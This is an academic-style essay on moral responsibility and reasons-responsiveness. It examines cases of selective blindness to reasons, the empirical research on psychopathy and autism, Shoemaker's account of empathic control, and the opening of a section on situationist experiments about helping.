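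Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against performing it. This is a claim about the freedom of an action, whereas Coates and Swenson's is about the responsibility of the agent. It is also broader than the measures discussed so far, because it includes reasons *for* what the agent did as well as reasons to do otherwise.

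The addition makes a difference to the pair at the airport. Thomas stayed in because of the film, and might well have gone if there had been nothing on, so his staying was sensitive to the reasons in favour of it. Marcia would have stayed on the couch whether there was a good film, a bad film or no television at all. Kaiserman's starting idea therefore lets us rank Thomas's omission as freer than Marcia's without working out how far away the fire is. It also helps to explain Fred, who stays in whether or not there is any reason to. It helps with the callous friend too, if he stayed to do something he wanted to do, since his selfishness would then make him quite sensitive to reasons in favour of staying. But the phrase "to the extent that" isn't enough on its own to rank Nora and Piet, because one person can be more sensitive than another in how near the closest response is or in how many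 responses there are.

Degrees of responsibility also raise the question of whether to keep a threshold. Coates and Swenson keep one. The legal philosopher Michael Moore noticed that his own theory could provide only a scale, not a binary distinction between responsible and non-responsible conduct, and called this implication potentially "disquieting" (Kaiserman 2023, *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*). But dropping the threshold may help with Fred's case. Mele and Fischer could then agree that he is responsible to a very small degree for missing the wedding, and there would be no further question about whether he is responsible.

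## A man who cannot see one person's pain as a reason

Fred, Marcia and Thomas all saw what they had reason to do but failed to do it. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man, Tony, who can't see the reason itself. Tony slaps you across the face, and he can't recognise that your pain is a reason not to. He does recognise everyone else's pain, such as Jessica's or Brian's, as a reason not to slap them.

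Tony can't recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you, in the strict sense that there is no possible scenario in which his actual kind of mechanism operates and he recognises it. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that he is not morally responsible for the slap, because it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. A referee suggested that someone who acts on a morally reprehensible reason might be responsible even if he can't recognise the reasons against what he does. They therefore specify that Tony has no morally reprehensible reason and only wants to amuse his friends.

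### Tony and the four clauses

Tony easily satisfies three of the four clauses of moderate reasons-responsiveness. In many scenarios he deliberates in the same way about slapping somebody else and recognises a sufficient reason not to (clause 1). Another person's pain is a moral reason (clause 3). And in at least one scenario he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her (clause 4).

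That leaves clause 2, which requires an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini see no reason to think that Tony's pattern fails this requirement, since Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes and Tony is mistaken only about you.

This is the least secure step in the argument. An allowance for mistakes most naturally covers occasional slips, but Tony misses the same reason every time. Even if the slap would hurt you twice as much as it would hurt Jessica, he would see her pain as a sufficient reason but not yours. This looks like the mistake of the concertgoer who sees that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is. Tony could not tell the imaginary interviewer what was different about you.

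Fischer and Ravizza could therefore say that Tony's pattern is not understandable, so he is not responsible for slapping you. But Tony uses the same mechanism when he slaps Jessica. If it fails clause 2, he isn't responsible for that slap either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to slap her and does it anyway. Todd and Tognazzini's dilemma is that the theory wrongly blames Tony for slapping you if his pattern is understandable, and wrongly excuses him for slapping Jessica, Brian and everyone else if it isn't.

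The difficulty about Jessica is more serious because it does not depend on how much irregularity we tolerate. Clause 2 applies to the mechanism as a whole, so a gap in one place excuses either everything the agent does from that mechanism or nothing. The concertgoer illustrates this too, since it is odd that his failure to see a problem with a price of $6 million should excuse him for buying at $50.

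Fischer and Ravizza could also reuse their answer about Fred and say that Tony is responsible but not blameworthy. Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, describes responsibility as the "gateway" to blameworthiness. Responsibility requires only a minimal kind of control, which robots and people having epileptic seizures lack. Blameworthiness also depends on other things, such as how the person acquired his values and how hard it was for him to resist his desires. Fischer's example, which he admits is contentious, is a woman who kills her husband after long and brutal abuse, under pressure that falls short of compulsion.

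This answer works less well for Tony than for Fred, who could have resisted his urge to stay at home. Tony can never see your pain as a reason, so he is more like the person with the irresistible urge, whom Fischer and Ravizza do not hold responsible. It would be strange if being completely unable to react to a reason removed responsibility but being completely unable to recognise it did not.

### Three repairs

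Todd and Tognazzini trace the problem to an asymmetry in the theory. Fischer and Ravizza claim that an agent who can react to one reason can react to any, but they make no such claim about receptivity, so their theory allows someone to recognise reasons well in general and still be blind to one of them.

The simplest repair is to claim that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece. Tony would then be impossible, because anyone who can recognise Jessica's pain as a reason can also recognise yours. But many critics, including Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson, already reject the claim about reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini add that Fischer has argued that the fundamentals of the theory can survive without it, so it would be unfortunate to have to add a second claim of the same kind. The second claim is also less plausible, since local blindness to reasons seems possible. And it would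 make clause 2 redundant, because the shoplifter with the literary teenager, who recognises one reason not to steal, would count as able to recognise all the others.

A more modest repair is to say that receptivity is uniform within each type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing and support it with an example. Your friend breaks a promise to Jim and admits that the promise was a reason not to do what he did. Then he breaks a promise to Jill and says he can't see how that promise was a reason for anything. We would probably reply that he does see it and is being obstinate, or that he was mistaken or lying when he talked about Jim. Similarly, if Tony can see anyone's pain as a reason, he can see yours as one.

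The philosopher Randolph Clarke pointed out to them that the case can be rebuilt one level up. Let Tony be blind to all reasons that concern pain but receptive to every other type, such as promises and property, and put him in a situation where somebody's pain is the only reason not to act. He can't recognise that reason, so he still seems not to be responsible. Yet he recognises every other type of reason, and if the theory can't demand perfection, his mechanism still passes. (He is not blind to moral reasons altogether, which clause 3 would rule out.)

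It is also unclear what counts as a type. Many people treat a dog's pain as a reason but give no weight to a fish's. If all pain belongs to one type, the repair implies that these people can see the fish's pain as a reason, which may not be true. If a dog's pain and a fish's pain belong to different types, we need some ground for saying that your pain and Jessica's belong to the same type.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer a third repair, which adds a condition to the existing clauses. There must be a scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the *same* sufficient reason to do otherwise is present, and the agent recognises it. They call this receptivity to the actual reason. Tony meets this condition when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you. The rebuilt Tony, who cannot see anyone's pain as a reason, fails it whenever pain is the only reason against what he does, so this repair handles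 the case that defeated the previous one.

But an extra condition can only excuse people, so it can't make anyone responsible who already fails clause 2. If Tony's pattern is not understandable, he is still excused for slapping Jessica, and that half of the dilemma remains. The repair works only if Fischer and Ravizza also read clause 2 leniently enough for Tony to pass. They can now do so, because the new condition deals with the gap that a lenient reading would let through.

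This leniency has a limit. Suppose Ines is Tony's opposite and sees your pain as a reason but nobody else's. She slaps you anyway, knowing that she shouldn't. She recognises the reason not to slap you, but her pattern of recognition is hard to call understandable, so the amended theory will probably excuse her. One might reply that she doesn't grasp why pain matters and is just attached to you. But if she does grasp it in your case, a broad pattern no longer seems necessary for responsibility.

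### Fischer's own requirement

According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer himself was the first to notice a version of the problem. His published statements also suggest that he should welcome the third repair. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes the 1998 book on the purpose of clause 2. The agent must show an understandable pattern of recognition to make it plausible that his mechanism has the "cognitive power" to recognise the actual incentive to do otherwise. The pattern was therefore meant as evidence of this power, which Tony lacks even though he shows such a pattern.

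Fischer relied on the same power in his reply to Pereboom, two years before Todd and Tognazzini's paper appeared. He imagines a man named Brown who meets all the conditions for guidance control and considers an incentive to do otherwise, but does not act on it. If determinism is true, Brown could not have acted on it, and he complains that it is unfair to hold him responsible. Fischer would reply that Brown's choice came from a mechanism "keyed to" the actual incentive, meaning that the mechanism had the power to respond differently to that very incentive. Fischer contrasts this with the view of R. Jay Wallace, who requires only that the agent have a general capacity when he acts.

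Pereboom had suggested replying to Brown differently, by arguing that the agent's mechanism did respond to the incentive to act as he did. Fischer declines the suggestion because Brown's complaint is about the incentive the agent did not follow.

Tony could make Brown's complaint, and Fischer could not give him the same answer, because Tony's mechanism has no power to respond to your pain. So the third repair requires only a small change to Fischer and Ravizza's account. They have to give up the assumption that an orderly pattern of recognition guarantees the power to recognise the reason at hand, but they can still require the agent to have this power.

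### What it takes to be able to recognise a reason

Like clause 4, the new condition requires only one scenario, and it has the same weakness. Suppose Tony would see your pain as a reason not to slap you, but only if you were humming a certain tune. The mechanism and the reason are the same in that scenario, so he now meets the condition. But you weren't humming, and it is hard to believe that he is a fair target for blame just because he would have seen the reason if you had been.

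We could strengthen the condition by requiring the agent to recognise the reason in most scenarios where it is present. That would excuse Tony again, but it would miss another kind of blind spot. In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) uses Achilles' heel as an analogy for gaps in people's responsiveness. Achilles was invulnerable to nearly every blow, but the blow that wounded his heel would have done so every time.

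One of Heering's examples is Razvan, a sensible man who normally judges the evidence about his spouse's fidelity well. But if he sees her smile at another man while tilting her head in a certain way, he becomes so jealous that he can't see the reasons to trust her. One day this happens and he decides to leave her. He can be this jealous without flying into a rage. Heering imagines him looking carefully at the evidence, and the longer he looks, the more obvious her betrayal seems to him.

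Heering thinks Razvan is not responsible for this decision. Someone might reply that he should have gone to therapy, but then he would be responsible for neglecting his jealousy, and his responsibility for leaving would only derive from that. Heering also rules this out by stipulating that the blind spot has never appeared before and that Razvan did not know about it.

Razvan meets even the stronger form of the third repair's condition. Suppose his reason to trust his spouse is that she has been honest with him for years. That reason is present in all the scenarios in which she holds her head a little differently, and he recognises it in nearly all of them. His blindness depends on a circumstance unrelated to the reason, so it disappears when that circumstance changes. Tony's blindness, by contrast, always concerns your pain, so we can find it by looking at scenarios that involve your pain.

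The obvious response is to hold the smile and the tilted head fixed as well. Razvan would then lack the narrower capacity to respond to reasons for and against leaving a partner who is smiling in that way. Heering objects, first, that we tell abilities apart by what they produce. A singer who can sing any David Bowie song except *Life on Mars* lacks a specific ability. But a singer who chokes up on Bowie only when a former lover is in the room lacks no specific ability, because singing in front of the lover is the same type of action in different circumstances. Likewise, leaving a spouse who tilts her head is the same type of action as leaving any other spouse. Heering also objects that the narrower capacity can have blind spots of its own.

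The first objection is debatable, since we do speak of people who can drive but can't drive in snow. The second is harder to answer. We can keep adding details until the description leaves no room for another blind spot, but by then it includes everything about the situation. Suppose a man shuts a door on your hand because he is reading a message on his phone. If we hold his distraction fixed, he couldn't have recognised your pain as a reason either, and carelessness would always be an excuse.

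Fischer and Ravizza might say that jealousy, rather than ordinary deliberation, was the mechanism that produced Razvan's decision. Heering replies that this is circular if they single out jealousy only because it doesn't respond to reasons. When a car stalls because its engine is broken, we still say the engine caused the stall. Similarly, Heering thinks Razvan's usual way of thinking about his marriage produced the decision, but was flawed.

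Heering's own conclusion is more radical than any repair. He thinks control depends on whether reasons explain the action in the right way, and that other scenarios are irrelevant. The agent must exercise a capacity to respond to reasons, not just have one. Razvan's cousin Daniele has a similar blind spot, but his always makes him decide to stay. On Heering's view, Daniele deserves no credit for staying, even when staying is right, and this seems correct. The distracted man is still a difficulty, because we blame him even though he didn't exercise his capacity to recognise your pain as a reason.

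### A bigot with the same blindness

Todd and Tognazzini's condition may also excuse people we want to blame. Imagine a bigot who sees everyone's pain as a reason except the pain of people in one ethnic group. He slaps a man from that group to amuse his friends. He has the same motive as Tony and the same kind of blindness, but his blindness covers more people. If he really can't see the man's pain as a reason, the condition excuses him too.

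In its original form, the condition excuses few real bigots, because one scenario in which they see the reason is enough to show that they could have seen it. Perhaps this man would have seen it if his victim had looked like his own brother. But the same lenient condition also counts Tony as responsible because of the tune. The table shows whether each person counts as able to recognise the reason he ignored under each version of the condition, from lenient to strict.

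| Person | In at least one scenario with the same reason | In most scenarios with the same reason | In most of those that also share the circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony, with no exceptions | Unable | Unable | Unable |
| Tony, with the exception for the tune | Able | Unable | Unable |
| The bigot, with the exception for a lookalike | Able | Unable | Unable |
| Razvan | Able | Able | Unable |
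| The distracted man | Able | Able | Unable |

No version of the condition lets us blame the bigot while excusing the Tony who would respond to the tune, or blame the distracted man while excusing Razvan. If these people differ in responsibility, the explanation must be something other than the range of scenarios in which they recognise the reason.

The bigot's history can explain some of the difference if he dulled his own sense of other people's suffering, as the racist does in Coates and Swenson's reply to their referee. But a man who grew up among bigots may never have had a clear opportunity to see things differently.

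It may also matter that some bigots fail to use a capacity they have. Capacitarianism, as Ayars describes it, holds that a person is culpable for unwitting wrongdoing insofar as she had, but did not exercise, the capacity to be aware of what made the act wrong. Ayars defends a version on which someone who acts wrongly out of factual ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance was caused by a failure to exercise a rational capacity, such as the capacity to recognise reasons for beliefs. This fits a bigot who thinks that members of the group hardly feel pain, even though he has heard them cry out and would draw the right conclusion from the same evidence about anyone else. Tony's case is different because he knows exactly how much the slap will hurt you and can't see why that counts against it.

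It also doesn't fit a bigot who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. The natural complaint about him is that his action expresses contempt or indifference, which is what resentment responds to on Strawson's account. But Tony's slap seems to express indifference to you as well. Todd and Tognazzini rule out a reprehensible motive for the slap, but they call his blindness inexplicable and leave its cause open. In real life, someone who cares about everybody's pain except one person's usually despises that person. If Tony is blind to your pain because he despises you, it would be natural to resent him for the slap, even if he can no longer see your pain as a reason. Resentment seems out of place if a brain injury caused the blindness. The third repair excuses him in both cases, because he would recognise the same reasons in the same scenarios either way.

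## People with limited access to moral reasons: psychopathy and autism

Tony could not see one person's pain as a reason. Philosophers often describe psychopathy as a similar inability that extends to nearly everybody's pain. Psychologists associate the condition with superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Some people with psychopathy are intelligent and good at looking after their own interests, so they respond to many reasons, but perhaps not to other people's claims on them.

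### Prudence without morality

Viktor, a hypothetical landlord, wants an elderly tenant to leave so that he can raise the rent. In January he turns off her heating and tells her the boiler has broken. He has thought this through, and would have left the heating on if an inspector had been coming that week. He also sees that if a £5,000 fine is too much to risk, so is a £10,000 one. He knows the tenant will be cold and frightened, and that other people would call this wrong. But he doesn't see why her being cold should count against turning off the heating.

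Viktor satisfies clauses 1, 2 and 4 of Fischer and Ravizza's standard but fails clause 3, which requires that some of the reasons he recognises be moral ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement stops the theory from attributing moral responsibility to non-moral agents. A dog may respond to rewards and punishments in an orderly way, but nobody thinks it deserves resentment for stealing food. The clause also suits Fischer and Ravizza's Strawsonian starting point, since Strawson exempts people with no moral sense from blame.

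The result is uncomfortable because Viktor is the sort of person people want to blame. It is also very broad. Clause 3 applies to his mechanism as a whole, so he isn't morally responsible for anything he does from it, whether he breaks a promise or gives money to a hospital for the publicity.

The number of people clause 3 excludes depends on what counts as recognising a moral reason. Viktor can predict which actions others will condemn, and in that thin sense he recognises moral reasons. But he doesn't count the tenant's discomfort as a reason, so he isn't receptive to it.

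Some psychologists conclude that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care. This could describe either Viktor or his brother Anton. Anton sees that the tenant's suffering is a strong reason to leave the heating on, but such reasons never move him. He meets clause 3, and he also meets clause 4 because he would react to a large fine. Anton is therefore responsible under Fischer and Ravizza's theory and Viktor is not, although the brothers might behave identically all their lives.

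### Is it fair to blame him?

Many philosophers agree with Fischer and Ravizza that responsibility requires moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Susan Wolf argued for this in 1987 with the story of JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raises him to be a sadistic tyrant like himself. JoJo imprisons and tortures people, and he is happy to have the desires that lead him to do so. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because he could not help being mistaken about his values. His upbringing matters only because it left him unable to see that his actions are wrong, so her argument should also cover someone born with the same inability.

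R. Jay Wallace develops the point about fairness by arguing that blame can harm its target, and that it seems unreasonable to expose people to that harm for ignoring considerations they can't grasp. Gary Watson adds that resentment is an early form of communication. It makes a moral demand, and there is little point in making a demand of someone who can't understand it.

One might object that Viktor had a good opportunity to avoid blame. He knew the rules, he knew that people would blame him for breaking them, and he could have left the heating on for purely selfish reasons. Wallace and Watson could answer that the tenant demands that Viktor take her seriously, and that he had no opportunity to do so. Obeying out of self-interest would not meet that demand. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what people demand when they blame someone, as well as on whether that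 person could have avoided blame.

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert reject the competence requirement. Their view is called attributionism because it bases blame on whether an action is attributable to the agent as a reflection of his judgements about what matters. On this view, Viktor's action is blameworthy simply because it reflects his judgement that the tenant's comfort doesn't matter, even if he can't be expected to see his mistake. Smith and Talbert also describe blame as a form of moral protest. The tenant can reasonably protest against what Viktor did to her even if he will never understand why.

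Neil Levy and David Shoemaker object that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. Disrespecting someone requires being able to understand the norm one violates, so Viktor's action may not express the kind of ill will that calls for blame. McKenna similarly thinks that the will of people with severe moral impairments lacks the moral quality that we assess when we blame someone.

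This is partly right, since a colour-blind driver who passes a red warning light hasn't judged the warning unimportant. But the driver doesn't know that the light is red, whereas Viktor knows that the tenant is cold, includes this in his plan and gives it no weight against what he wants. His attitude to her is closer to contempt than the driver's attitude to the warning is.

Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: attributability, which concerns what an action shows about someone's character; answerability, which concerns the judgements behind it; and accountability, which concerns the person's regard for others. Viktor's cruelty shows something about his character, and he can answer for his judgement because he can say why he preferred the higher rent. But he may not be accountable if he cannot have any regard for the tenant.

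Brink and Nelkin rely on a similar distinction. If someone acts maliciously but serious mental illness prevents him from making competent decisions, they think hard feelings towards him can still be appropriate, but resentment and indignation cannot.

The division doesn't end the dispute, because attributionists think that whatever makes an action attributable to someone is also enough to hold him accountable for it. The disagreement is partly about what resentment involves. Resentment misrepresents Viktor if it includes the thought that he could have shown more regard, but it may be accurate if it includes only the thought that he acted with ill will. Pamela Hieronymi and Talbert have suggested that there may be more than one kind of resentment, in which case each side could be right about a different kind.

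### Experiments on moral and conventional wrongs

Whether people with psychopathy resemble Viktor is an empirical question, and much of the philosophical debate about it goes back to a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Blair. Blair tested patients in psychiatric hospitals who, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, fell into the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. He used a task that psychologists had developed for children. As Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children hear about various kinds of misbehaviour and say whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. From about age three, they reliably say that the teacher can permit talking in class but can't make it acceptable to hit someone or pull their hair. The task also covers how serious each act is and why it is wrong.

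Blair's patients did not draw this distinction reliably. Oddly, they tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, even if someone in authority allowed them. If they had thought that hitting is wrong only because there is a rule against it, they should have said that the teacher could permit it. Blair thought the patients wanted to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. This is plausible, but if so, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed. Levy adds that the sample was small.

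Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, compared boys with high (45), medium (31) and low (39) psychopathy scores. When the boys judged the acts under the normal rules, the groups did not differ in how well they distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, but the high scorers tended to regard both types as more permissible than the low scorers did. According to Levy, however, the high scorers could not reliably use independence from authority to tell which wrongs were moral.

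In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that offenders could not make a good impression by condemning everything. They gave offenders a list of acts, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, and had them sort the list. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted how accurately people sorted the acts, but the part of the score that measures emotional traits did predict worse performance. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers.

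Levy thinks the change made the task easier and altered what it measured. Participants knew how many acts belonged in each category, and they had to judge what most people would think rather than what they themselves thought. An anthropologist could do this for a community whose morality she rejects, and Viktor would probably do well at it too. The experiment is good evidence that people with psychopathy can learn which acts others consider morally wrong, but it doesn't show that they regard the wrongness as a reason.

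Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and others had people rank the considerations that bear on a moral problem, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in the dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in decisions and about 1% of the variation in moral reasoning.

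The meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that people with psychopathy fail to understand moral principles. But it didn't cover the moral/conventional task, and its measures don't test receptivity directly. Someone who would push one man off a bridge to save five may be counting all six lives as reasons. The weak average may also hide stronger effects that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a 2021 study, found that the four components of a standard psychopathy checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated physical harm from emotional distress, which ordinary dilemmas are not designed to do, and found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing others distress.

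A study in the 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* comes closer to testing the difference between knowing a moral standard and holding it. American online workers read moral dilemmas and judged either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both people's understanding of society's standards and their own standards. If it affected only their understanding, it should be related to both sets of answers in the same way, whereas if it affected only their own standards, it should show up mainly in the personal judgements.

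This still leaves Viktor and Anton hard to tell apart. Someone who says that an action is personally acceptable to him may see no reason against it, or may see one and disregard it. Even if he sees none, his answer doesn't show that he was *unable* to see one, as the competence requirement concerns ability. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris concludes that experiments have largely failed to confirm that psychopaths can't make moral judgements. That seems right, which means that Viktor is so far more clearly defined than any group of real people.

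Another finding raises a problem for clause 3. In some studies, people with psychopathic traits showed less concern than others about harm and fairness, but normal or nearly normal concern about loyalty, authority and purity. Another study found less concern in all five areas. If loyalty provides moral reasons, a man who recognises only those moral reasons satisfies clause 3, and on Fischer and Ravizza's theory he is responsible for cruelty as well as for disloyalty. He is then much like the version of Tony who is blind to all pain but sees other reasons. With Todd and Tognazzini's added condition, he would be responsible when he betrays a friend, but not when the only reason against his action is that it hurts someone.

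### Reduced blame

Levy argues that people with psychopathy deserve less blame for their actions whether or not they have moral knowledge, so he doesn't think the experiments have to settle that question. His reason is that their actions have less moral content, which depends on what the agent intends and which considerations the agent takes to be relevant. An action has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when he disregards moral reasons he is aware of, and the least when he doesn't register them at all.

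Levy supports this by imagining a psychopath in a community that wrongly thinks people have a duty to help hunt down escaped slaves. The psychopath doesn't join the hunt, because this rule matters no more to him than any other. He deserves no blame for breaking it. But from his point of view, breaking a rule against hurting people is no different, so Levy concludes that his ignorance also excuses him when he hurts people.

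The example gives no reason to think that the psychopath's ignorance would excuse him for hurting someone. Staying away from the hunt wrongs nobody, so even a person with excellent moral judgement would deserve no blame for it, and we don't need the psychopath's ignorance to explain why he is blameless. The example does show that he deserves no *praise* for staying away. Perhaps praise and blame should have the same requirements here, but an attributionist can say that praise requires good will while blame requires only its absence.

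Another of Levy's arguments concerns planning. Harming a person interferes with plans and projects that stretch over years, and Levy thinks that someone who can't project himself into the past and future can't fully grasp this harm. One imprisoned psychopath told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. If such men don't understand what it is to have a life that one plans, they can't intend to damage such a life.

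Levy accepts that this argument applies mostly to lower-functioning psychopaths, since others plan well. It gives no reason to excuse Viktor, whose scheme depends on knowing what the tenant wants from the coming months. It also suggests that philosophers' usual example, the prudent person who is blind only to morality, doesn't fit many real people with psychopathy, who don't manage their own interests very well either.

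### Adam and his friend's brother

A theory that excuses psychopaths on the ground that they lack empathy, and therefore lack access to moral reasons, might wrongly treat autistic people as not morally responsible too, since they often have difficulty working out what others think and feel.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not have this consequence. Nathan Stout points out in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* that autistic people distinguish moral from conventional wrongs at least as well as others do, and can judge that harming someone would be wrong even if an authority permitted it, so they easily satisfy clause 3. Stout instead objects that an autistic person can meet Fischer and Ravizza's whole standard and still not be responsible for a particular action.

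His example is Adam, an autistic man who follows the norms of politeness and knows that he shouldn't cause people pain. He meets a friend in a restaurant and politely asks whether her brother is well. Adam knows that the brother is in prison. The friend is deeply ashamed of this, so the question hurts her. Adam would have had to imagine how he would feel in her position to foresee this, and Stout supposes that he couldn't.

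The supposition draws on experiments about counterfactual thinking. In a study by Donald Peterson and Dermot Bowler (2000), autistic participants did as well as others when asked what would have happened if an event had not occurred. They had more trouble saying where a puppet would think its ball was after another puppet had moved it. Among those who answered the counterfactual questions correctly, 44% of the autistic participants passed the puppet test, compared with 76% of the typically developing control group. Autistic children did better when Grant, Riggs and Boucher (2004) told them what the character in the story believed. Stout infers that the difficulty lies in thinking of the other situation unprompted, rather than in reasoning about it. These are group differences, and many of the autistic participants passed the puppet test.

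Adam does seem blameless, but it is doubtful that he lacks control. The reason not to ask about the brother is that it will hurt his friend, and Adam recognises hurting people as a reason. He just doesn't know that this question will hurt her. Fischer and Ravizza's theory covers only the control condition, so they can excuse him separately for his ignorance, as they would excuse someone who hadn't heard about the prison sentence. Stout might reply that Adam knew the relevant facts and was unable to draw the conclusion, but being unable to work something out is often a good excuse for not knowing it.

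The table compares Adam with the two brothers. Its last column imagines that somebody points out in time that the action will hurt someone.

| Person | Knows it will hurt someone | Counts this as a reason | If somebody points it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | Yes | He doesn't ask the question |
| Anton | Yes | Yes | He goes ahead, knowing he shouldn't |
| Viktor | Yes | No | He goes ahead and sees no objection |

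Adam has difficulty reading other people's feelings, while Viktor reads them well but is indifferent to them. Describing both as having a "lack of empathy" obscures the difference that matters most for blame. The distinction is less sharp in real life. Stout cites studies in which autistic people had trouble telling intentional from accidental harm, which could affect what moral considerations they can use. He adds that other studies found a milder impairment.

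Stout also uses autism to argue against Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Some psychologists think that people make moral decisions in two ways, by planning with a model of the situation and by following habits that past rewards have built up. Stout suggests that autistic people rely more on habits and rules. An autistic person might then recognise a reason that calls for planning but be unable to act on it, even though she reacts easily to reasons that a rule covers. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the two ways of deciding are separate mechanisms, but Stout argues that they interact too closely to be separate.

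He concludes that the theory would need to require both receptivity to the actual reason, as Todd and Tognazzini propose, and a regular pattern of reactivity. He thinks this would be hard to distinguish from strong reasons-responsiveness, which would excuse every weak-willed shoplifter. That doesn't follow, because Todd and Tognazzini require only one scenario in which the agent recognises the actual reason, and a regular pattern of reactions can have exceptions. A shoplifter who usually resists temptation could satisfy both requirements on the day he gives in. The strengthened theory would be more demanding than Fischer and Ravizza's, but weak-willed agents could still be responsible under it.

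### Empathic control

The difference between Adam and Viktor suggests that seeing other people's interests as reasons may be a separate ability. Shoemaker (2022) defends roughly this idea in *Empathic Control*. He starts with two familiar kinds of control. We have voluntary control over actions, because we can choose to perform them. We have what he calls evaluative control over attitudes such as fear or contempt, because they should change when our judgements do. Shoemaker thinks people are also responsible for something that neither kind covers.

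Suppose the music at your party is keeping your neighbour awake and you don't turn it down. You might dislike her and be pleased to disturb her. You might see that you ought to turn it down but care more about the party. Or it might never occur to you that her lying awake is a reason to do anything. Shoemaker says that in this last case you lack "reasonish regard" for her, meaning that facts about her interests don't appear to you as possible reasons. You can't make yourself see them that way by an act of will, and he argues that you can't do it by judging that it would be good to, either.

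On his account, taking up another person's perspective in the demanding sense means appreciating her reasons for wanting what she wants and being open to feeling her setbacks as she does. When you return to your own point of view, her interests then tend to look like reasons for you too. Empathic control is this process at work. Psychopaths can identify what other people want and use the knowledge to exploit them, but other people's interests don't come to look like reasons to them. On this definition, Adam's difficulty comes earlier in the process, because he has trouble taking up his friend's perspective unless someone describes it to him. Nothing in Stout's example suggests that he would be indifferent to her feelings once he understood them.

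On this view, someone who lacks the capacity for empathy is not an appropriate target of blame for failing to have reasonish regard. A temporary failure of empathy can also excuse someone. Shoemaker's example is a nurse who has spent the day with too many suffering patients and can't summon any more empathy for her partner in the evening.

One natural objection is that empathic control isn't control, because coming to see something in a new light usually just happens to a person. Shoemaker replies that Fischer and Ravizza already treat receptivity to reasons as part of a responsible agent's mechanism, although nobody chooses what strikes them as a reason. The reply is fair, but it suggests that empathic control may be one of the capacities that make up receptivity to moral reasons, rather than a separate condition. If so, Fischer and Ravizza could use it to explain why Viktor fails clause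 3 without adding anything to their theory.

Angela Smith offers a rival explanation. She describes a passenger on a crowded subway who sees someone standing with two full bags of groceries but doesn't notice that the person needs a seat. Smith argues that what we notice depends on what we judge to be important, so the passenger's failure falls under evaluative control. Shoemaker replies that she stretches "judgement" to include everything people care about, and that people often care about things regardless of their judgements, as when a parent still loves a child who has become a serial killer. He adds that people often make up explanations for their reactions afterwards.

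His examples show that caring doesn't always follow judgement, but Smith can agree that people are sometimes irrational. Judgement also seems to influence what people notice, at least slowly. Someone who decides that her neighbours matter more than she used to think may well begin to notice how loud her music is.

Empathy also may not be the only way to acquire regard for others. Stout reports that many autistic people rely on explicit moral rules. Suppose a woman turns her music down at eleven because she believes one mustn't keep people awake, and has never imagined being her neighbour. She treats the neighbour's sleep as a reason to turn it down, and it would be odd to say she doesn't take the neighbour seriously. If she forgot one night, the neighbour could reasonably be annoyed with her. Shoemaker needs to allow for people like her, either by counting their reliance on rules as a kind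 of empathy, which would stretch the word, or by accepting that there are other ways to control how one sees people's interests.

Shoemaker presents his conclusion as conditional. If responsibility always requires control, and people are responsible for failing to see something as a reason, then some kind of control must cover such failures. One could instead deny that responsibility requires control, as Scanlon and George Sher do. We could then still excuse the nurse, because her silence after a long shift shows very little about how much she cares for her partner. But we would lose the main ground for excusing Viktor, because his indifference to the tenant is entirely his own attitude, even if he could never have had a different one.

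## People who help only when the situation favours it

Viktor's indifference to his tenant is unusual. Most people respond to the needs of others, but experiments in social psychology suggest that small features of the situation, such as being late or having company, can determine whether they help. Situationism is the view that such features influence behaviour in powerful and surprising ways. Philosophers first used it to question whether people have stable traits like honesty and compassion. More recently they have asked whether it also threatens moral responsibility, since they usually treat ordinary adults as clear cases of reasons-responsive agents.

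### Three experiments on helping

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a stranger whom robbers have left half dead. The experimenters told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man whom the experimenters had placed in a doorway, where he slumped, coughed and groaned.

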